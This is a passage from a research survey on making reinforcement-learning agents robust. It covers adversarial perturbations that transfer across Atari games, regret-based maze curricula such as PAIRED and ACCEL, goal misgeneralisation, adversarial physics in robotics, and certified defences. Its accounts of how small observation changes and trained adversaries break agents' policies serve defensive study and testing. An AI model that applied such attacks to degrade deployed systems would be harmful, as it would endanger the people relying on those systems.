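Kenton and colleagues found that averaging nine networks clearly reduced how often their agents entered the lava in small grids, but combining five agents made no significant difference in a simplified CoinRun. Disagreement among the five still gave some warning of a fall into lava one step ahead when they had trained on ten levels, though it was less useful with more training levels or for predictions over a longer period.

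The argument applies best to failures in which the agent has time to change course. An agent that walks up the same dead end until time runs out is making the mistake that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake when it kept trying to pick up a key from the neighbouring cell. A humanoid that topples within a second has no time to try anything else. It could still hedge by moving more cautiously from the start, but only if it could tell that the pose was risky.

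### Sensitive directions that networks share

Some patterns of small changes mislead an agent when applied to many different images. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, calls such a pattern a high-sensitivity direction. It lowers the agent's score a great deal, whereas random noise of the same size barely affects the score.

Korkmaz computed a pattern from a single frame of an Atari game and added it to every frame of another episode. The table shows how far the score fell, as a percentage of the difference between the agent's normal score and its score when it takes the worst possible action at every step.

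| Game | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76% | 50% | 8% |
| RoadRunner | 96% | 82% | 3% |
| JamesBond | 61% | 91% | 4% |
| CrazyClimber | 98% | 99% | 5% |
| TimePilot | 52% | 31% | 3% |
| Pong | 100% | 95% | 5% |

A pattern from one game often did great damage in another, even though a separate agent had learned each game. But with a second method of computing the patterns, those from other games had almost no effect in three of the six games, so this transfer between games is far from universal.

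In JamesBond, the pattern kept pushing the agent towards one action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. Computing a new pattern for every frame did much less harm because the agent's mistakes then varied. Korkmaz takes consistent shifts like this as evidence that the pattern matches a feature the agent uses to choose actions. Such a feature could be useful in training and still be easy to disturb.

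Patterns computed from ordinary agents in the same game also lowered the scores of agents trained to resist this kind of attack, by 40% in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong. Korkmaz also reports consistent results for different network architectures.

Agents are sensitive to simple changes to the picture as well as to carefully computed patterns. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees removed nearly the whole score in BankHeist, and shifting it by one pixel removed 87% of the score in JamesBond. Training against computed patterns gave little protection against most of these changes. One such method made an agent almost immune to blurring in BankHeist, but agents trained against computed patterns collapsed under some brightness changes that ordinary agents tolerated.

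All of these experiments altered the agent's observations, not its surroundings, so they are only indirect evidence about why agents fail in certain layouts. A network that overreacts to a small change in its input might also overreact to a small but real change in a maze. KataGo's reaction to a broken ring may be an example. But sensitivity to a particular small change doesn't by itself explain why KataGo misjudges rings of many shapes and sizes.

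### Which explanations predict shared failures

Mazes that caused one DeepMind agent to fail also caused agents with different architectures to fail. The εR bound doesn't predict this on its own, because it implies only that agents with the same training distribution have little incentive to succeed in the same rare settings. Two agents could still fail in different ones. The other explanations predict some transfer, for different reasons, and a researcher could distinguish between them by changing one part of the training at a time.

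| Explanation | New architecture, same training mazes | Same architecture, other mazes from the same generator | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental gaps in the training mazes | Many failures remain | Most failures disappear | More mazes from the same generator |
| A misleading cue | Failures remain if both networks prefer the cue | Failures remain | Mazes in which the cue is wrong |
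| Failure to hedge | Failures remain where both agents misread the maze | Some failures remain | Training that rewards changing course |
| Sensitivity to particular images | Failures remain if the networks share the sensitivity | Failures probably remain | A different appearance, with the same layout |

The experiment would use two architectures and two separate samples of mazes from one generator. The researcher would train several agents for each of the four combinations of architecture and sample, search for mazes that defeat one agent, and then run all the other agents in those mazes. Agents that differ from the defeated one only in their random starting weights provide the baseline. If a maze defeats only 30% of these agents, 30% is also the most transfer anyone could expect to agents with the other architecture.

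The researcher could then change the wall colours and textures in the same mazes to test whether the agent is sensitive to particular images. Dhiman and colleagues found that removing the random textures from their mazes made no significant difference on average, but an average could hide an effect in the few mazes where an agent almost always fails. To test whether the agent fails to hedge, the researcher could check whether it repeats the same unsuccessful route, and whether it succeeds after someone turns it around.

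The ring trap in Go already provides part of this experiment, because it works to some extent against programs with different training games and architectures. An accidental gap in one program's training games can't explain that. A misleading cue that self-play fails to correct is a better explanation. The question is still open for the mazes, because we would expect transfer between architectures under nearly all of these explanations.

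## Whether training on difficult settings removes the failures

If an agent fails in certain settings because it seldom meets them in training, an obvious remedy is to find those settings and train it on them more often. The attempts described so far had mixed results. Racing agents crashed less after practising on crash-prone tracks, and cooking agents did better in untidy kitchens after retraining, but new adversaries still won many games against every defended Go program. The results depend heavily on how a training method selects difficult settings, and the settings where an agent performs worst are not always the most useful for training.

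### Three objectives on one table

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal of a maze, loses 1 point for every 100 steps it walks, and loses nothing by standing still. An attempt ends after 500 steps. In 98% of mazes a certain shortcut leads to the goal, in 1% an odd layout makes the shortcut fail, and in the remaining 1% walls seal off the goal. The table compares three policies. A policy's regret is how far its score falls below the best of the three policies' scores in the same maze.

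| Policy | Ordinary maze | Odd maze | Sealed maze | Average | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 9 | −5 | −5 | 8.72 | −5 | 11 |
| Explore | 8 | 6 | −5 | 7.85 | −5 | 5 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Standard training maximises the average and therefore favours the shortcut, which fails in every odd maze. Maximising the worst case favours standing still, but only because of the sealed mazes. Without them, exploring would have by far the best worst case, at 6. Minimising the greatest regret favours exploring, with or without the sealed mazes.

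An agent can learn to stand still, or nearly so. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in a small grid where some cells end the episode and take away a point. A planner that assumed the worst outcome for every move stayed away from the goal.

Minimising the greatest regret can also favour standing still. If attempts lasted 1,000 steps, exploring would lose 10 points in a sealed maze, which is more than the 9 points that standing still gives up in an ordinary maze. This doesn't happen if the agent loses no points for failing, because every policy then scores zero in a sealed maze and has no regret there. The maze experiments below use rewards of this kind.

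### Adversarial forces and physics

The worst-case objective has a long history in control problems, where the uncertain part is usually the physics. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task. It lists the states, the actions, the rewards and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single T with a set of possible ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable T:

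max over π of min over T of V(π, T)

For an aircraft controller, the set might cover a range of weights and weather conditions.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, distinguish two versions of this problem. In the static version, T stays the same for a whole episode, as the weight of a loaded aircraft roughly does. In the dynamic version, an adversary may pick a new T at every step. Most methods solve the dynamic version, because an algorithm can work through it one step at a time:

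V(s) = max over actions of min over T of E[r + γV(s′)]

The calculation finds the worst possible T for each action, then picks the action whose worst result is best. This normally requires the adversary to choose independently for every state and action. The adversary could then make a warehouse floor slippery wherever the robot brakes and rough wherever it needs to glide, a combination no real floor is likely to have. Policies trained against such unlikely combinations are often too cautious.

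Zouitine and colleagues propose a method that works with fixed physics instead:

1. Train an agent for one version of the physics.
2. Search the set for the version in which the current policy does worst.
3. Train an agent for that version too, then build a new policy that rates each action by the lowest value any of the agents gives it.
4. Repeat until the worst version found is no worse than the ratings predict.

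On standard robotics benchmarks, the method was competitive with the best existing methods. But it depends heavily on the search in the second step. If the search misses a version of the physics in which the policy does badly, training stops early and the policy looks more robust than it is.

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained agents to control robots while a second network, the adversary, pushed the robots. In one of their tasks, as Zouitine and colleagues describe it, the agent controls a one-legged robot while the adversary applies a force to the robot's foot at every time step. The agent learns to increase its return, and the adversary learns to reduce it. A limit on the force stops the adversary from simply knocking the robot over.

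This kind of training can get stuck at a point where neither network can improve through a small change, even though a much better policy exists. Later researchers tried to avoid this by training against several adversaries at once. Many robotics teams use a simpler approach called domain randomisation, which sets the physics parameters at random for each episode. It optimises average rather than worst-case performance, but has worked well in practice.

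### A second agent as a yardstick

PAIRED, the method in which Dennis and colleagues use a second agent to estimate regret, also trains a teacher that builds the mazes. Each round works as follows:

1. The teacher places the walls, the goal and the starting cell.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The second agent's return minus the first agent's return serves as the estimated regret.
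4. The first agent learns to reduce this difference, while the teacher and the second agent learn to increase it.

If the teacher seals off the goal, both agents score zero and the teacher gains nothing. It does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. As the first agent improves, the teacher has to find new ones.

The estimate can be wrong in either direction. If a solvable maze defeats both agents, the difference is zero and PAIRED treats the maze as if it were impossible. A difference can also arise by accident. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) found that in a racing task, the teacher often exploited the difference between the agents by producing simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. The teacher is also hard to train, because it makes dozens of choices before it receives any reward.

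### Replaying and editing mazes

Prioritized level replay selects mazes without a learned teacher. It generates mazes at random, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates. In the robust version, the agent learns only from the stored mazes.

Random generation finds useful mazes less and less often as the agent improves. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore added editing. Their method, ACCEL, repeats these steps:

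1. Occasionally generate a new maze, run the agent in it without training, and store the maze if the estimated regret is high enough.
2. Otherwise, pick a stored maze and train the agent in it.
3. Make a few random changes to that maze, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
4. Run the agent in the edited maze without training, and store it if the estimated regret is high enough.

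In the main version of ACCEL, every new maze starts as an empty room and becomes more complicated through dozens of edits. Like DeepMind's maze search, ACCEL relies on similar mazes having similar effects on the agent.

ACCEL estimates regret from the agent's predictions. At each step, part of the agent's network predicts how much reward will follow. The regret estimate is the average amount by which the results exceed these predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent correctly predicts its success rate once, at the start of each attempt. In a maze that it solves half the time, it predicts 0.5 and exceeds the prediction by 0.5 in half its attempts, so the estimate is 0.25.

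| Success rate in a solvable maze | True regret | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

ACCEL gives a maze that the agent never solves the same score as one it has mastered. This is a serious gap because the most striking DeepMind mazes were solvable, yet agents failed in them almost every time. ACCEL may still reach such mazes gradually by editing ones that the agent sometimes solves, but its scoring does not directly favor keeping them.

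The theory behind these methods assumes that an adversary picks the settings to maximise the agent's true regret. Suppose training settles at a point where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing alone, and call the agent's regret there R. No other choice of settings would raise the agent's regret, so R is its worst-case regret. No other policy would have a regret below R in the chosen settings, so every other policy's worst-case regret is at least R. The agent's worst-case regret is therefore as low as possible. But training isn't guaranteed to reach such a point, and a method that uses a score like the one in the table isn't maximising true regret.

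### From small mazes to large ones

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents that saw only the area near them in 15-by-15 mazes, for about 350 million steps on a single graphics processor. They then tested the agents in 12 kinds of maze that people had designed or another generator had produced. They took the results for PAIRED and the worst-case teacher from an earlier study whose training length was somewhat different.

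| Training method | Average success, 12 test mazes | Success in a four-room layout |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher that minimises the agent's return | 5% | 14% |
| PAIRED | 39% | 46% |
| Random mazes | 62% | 77% |
| Replay | 71% | 64% |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 88% | 90% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% | 72% |

The worst-case teacher did by far the most harm, as we would expect if it makes goals unreachable and leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Training with PAIRED also gave worse results than training on random mazes, despite PAIRED's better objective.

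ACCEL clearly raised the average, but it didn't remove failures in simple places. Agents whose training started with empty rooms solved one complicated labyrinth in every attempt but failed in more than a quarter of their attempts in the four-room layout. Each method had only five training runs, so the differences between methods in the four-room layout are uncertain, but the result there was again much weaker than the 90% average, even though the layout doesn't look difficult.

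The researchers also tested the agents in much larger mazes. In 51-by-51 mazes, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and replay's 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a rule that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. But in 101-by-101 mazes, the two versions of ACCEL succeeded only 8% and 7% of the time, compared with 4% both for replay and for training on random mazes.

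One possible explanation is that the agents had a small, constant chance of going wrong in each part of the maze. A 101-by-101 maze has about four times the area, and 0.53 to the fourth power is 0.08, which matches ACCEL's result. But the same calculation gives 0.4% for replay, a tenth of its actual result, so the match may be a coincidence.

ACCEL also helped a simulated two-legged robot walk on rough ground. On extremely difficult terrain with high stumps and wide pits, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for those trained with replay. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that agents trained by the other methods may have learned to avoid the penalty for falling by not trying to walk.

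These results are from 2022 and don't show the limits of current agents. Later work has improved the methods and exposed more of their side effects. Jiang studied agents that can't observe a property that the training method selects for. If 10% of real tracks are icy but half of the selected ones are, an agent that can't see the ice will learn to drive as if half of all tracks were icy. His correction adjusts training to match the real frequencies. The retrained racing agents that drove too slowly on ordinary tracks may have had a similar problem. In 2025, another group gave ACCEL exact regrets instead of estimates and used it to target mistakes that would appear in only one training maze in 100,000.

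### Selecting mazes that reveal a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, the failure seen in the agent that ran past its coin. They proved that training to minimise the greatest regret, unlike standard training, can't leave such a mistake in place.

If the agent observes the whole maze, a perfect policy has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within δ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most δ in each maze, however rare, and at most δ on average over any mixture of these mazes it meets later. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

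Maximising the worst case does not give this protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can leave the agent pursuing the wrong goal when even the best possible return in some mazes is low, for the same reason that the sealed mazes made standing still look like a good choice.

They tested the idea in three maze tasks, including the one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The mazes that could reveal the failure had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it could use.

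The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and compared random training against replay and ACCEL. They measured regret exactly, using an algorithm that solved each maze, and also estimated it by subtracting the agent's current average return in a maze from the highest return it had achieved there.

In the corner task, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of the mazes were revealing, about a tenth of the share that random training needed. ACCEL with exact regrets worked in all three tasks at every share tested, down to one in 100,000.

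Storing rare mazes lets the agent train on them far more often. Suppose a method samples a million mazes, finds ten revealing ones, and keeps them in a store of 4,000 mazes. If it replays the stored mazes equally often, the agent meets revealing mazes 250 times as often as it would if mazes were sampled at random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also kept one maze's walls fixed and varied only the cheese's position, testing 122 positions, which is nearly all of them. The mouse failed for fewer positions with better training methods and larger shares of revealing mazes, but the check covered only one trained agent per method and share.

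On the keys task, ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than ordinary random training. The estimates relied on the mouse's best past return, which was too low in mazes with only three chests because the mouse seldom got a high return there by chance. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is two chests. The method therefore favoured the ordinary mazes, where the mouse was more likely to have succeeded by luck, and ACCEL's edits made this bias worse than it was with replay alone.

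ACCEL's results also depend on which edits it can make. In the main experiments, an edit couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one. With edits that could, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original training mazes included no revealing ones. But the designer still has to let the relevant feature vary. If edits can't move the cheese out of the corner, they won't teach the mouse to look elsewhere. The reward must also be correct in the unusual mazes, and designers of real tasks may not have thought about what it should be there.

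### What robustness costs

Recent measurements of how much performance agents lose when they are made robust come mostly from attacks on observations, not on settings. They still help show what happens when an agent trains against a strong adversary.

Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots in three ways. The first was standard training, and the second used the strongest adversary they could train. The third combined some standard training with a weaker adversary, which tried to change the agent's choice of action as much as possible, whether or not this reduced the return. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of six attacks.

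| Robot | Standard training | Strongest adversary | Weaker adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary lowered ordinary performance by 32% to 72%. The attacks Li and colleagues study never change what the best action is, so in theory a single policy can still be best both with and without an attack. They conclude that the strongest adversary makes learning harder by creating mediocre policies that no small change can improve. With the weaker adversary, most of the loss in ordinary performance disappeared and robustness also improved, which supports their conclusion.

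*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also weakens the adversary, but according to how dangerous the situation is. An agent that has to cross a narrow bridge can't learn anything if the adversary always pushes it off. The method therefore requires that, from every state, a policy adapted to the attack can still achieve at least

worst return + α · (normal return − worst return)

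If the best possible return is 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, then with α set to 0.6, a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a complex task, so the method uses learned estimates.

In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength became robust mainly to that strength. Training with random strengths made them robust to a wider range of strengths. The best adaptive version, with α set to 0.6, did better than both, and also performed better without an attack. The tests covered only this robot and attacks on its observations, and the researchers left attacks on the physics for future work.

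Agents trained to withstand attacks can still perform worse when there is no attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduced a defence that had the best worst-case return of six methods in each of three robot tasks. On Hopper, its worst-case return was 1,569, compared with 1,129 for the next best method, but its return without an attack was 2,600, the lowest of the six. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer a different agent.

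Some defences reduce an agent's return more than the attacks do. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence in a lunar landing game and a driving simulator. Their defences process the observations of an already trained agent. The researchers divided each result by the agent's normal return, so a score of 1 means no loss.

Under attack, one lunar lander agent scored 0.79 without a defence and −2.02 with a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence in the landing game, where it raised another agent's score from 0.59 to 0.75. But it nearly halved the score of a driving agent that the attacks had not harmed. The benchmark doesn't include adversarial training, so we can't tell from it whether that works better. Its results are a reason for researchers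 to also measure how a defended agent performs without an attack.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Testing can show only that particular attacks fail. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wendl, Koller and colleagues aim for a proof that covers every attack up to a certain size.

Suppose a controller calculates its steering as 2x − y from two sensor readings, x = 1 and y = 0.5, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. The largest possible output is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8 and the smallest is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. No attack within the limit, known or unknown, can push the steering outside this range. Set-based training does something similar for a whole neural network. It passes a set of possible inputs through the network at once, calculates a set that must contain every possible output, and penalises the agent if that set is large.

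Wendl and colleagues could verify agents trained this way against input changes up to nine times as large as those they could verify for agents with standard training. They also found that agents trained on individual attacks improved only against the attack method they had trained on.

The guarantee covers small errors in what the agent observes, but not changes to the maze's layout. If a map represents an open cell as 0 and a wall as 1, adding one wall changes an input by its full range. A set that allowed every such change would contain an enormous number of mazes, and the set of possible outputs would probably be too large for a useful proof. Large rings of stones in Go are a similar case, because they aren't slightly altered versions of positions KataGo already handles well.

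A small output set doesn't make a decision correct. A controller that always steers straight ahead has the smallest possible output set, but it will leave the road at the first bend. Set-based training therefore has to balance robustness against accuracy. Proving that a robot stays safe over many steps also requires a mathematical model of how the robot moves, and the proof applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model is accurate.

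### Searching again after training

An agent that does well in the settings it trained on may have learned to handle only those settings, as the new attacks on KataGo showed. Evidence from other tasks suggests that limited tests often miss such failures.

Andam and colleagues attacked each of their agents with 2,328 trained adversaries, whereas most earlier work used between 30 and about 200. Each adversary had different training settings, such as how fast it learned. For one type of attack, the researchers compared the strongest 5% of adversaries against each of six defences and found very little overlap. A defence may therefore look safe when it is tested with an adversary tuned to break a different one. If only 1% of adversaries can break an agent, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 30 will include none that can.

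Averages were misleading here too. Andam and colleagues compared five agents, and the one with the best average result across attacks still failed catastrophically under some of them. Another agent had a worse average but did not fail catastrophically under any of the attacks.

Two studies got very different results for a defence called WocaR. In Li and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, WocaR's return under the worst of six attacks was 2,270. Andam and colleagues measured −89, even though their version had a higher return without an attack. Their larger search may explain part of the difference. But they also wrote their own implementation and left out a penalty that earlier studies had often added to such methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching more.

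Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Attacking six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task, not counting the time needed to tune the defences. Smaller random samples of up to 56 adversaries contained none stronger than the strongest from the full search, although the larger samples came closer.

The maze studies haven't tested agents this way. Parker-Holder and colleagues used a fixed collection of test mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly used random samples of revealing ones. Both are fair tests of whether an agent's skills extend beyond its training, but neither searches for the mazes where the trained agent does worst. A search that ran an ACCEL agent for 20,000 episodes of at most 250 steps each would take up to 5 million steps, less than 2% of the steps used to train it.
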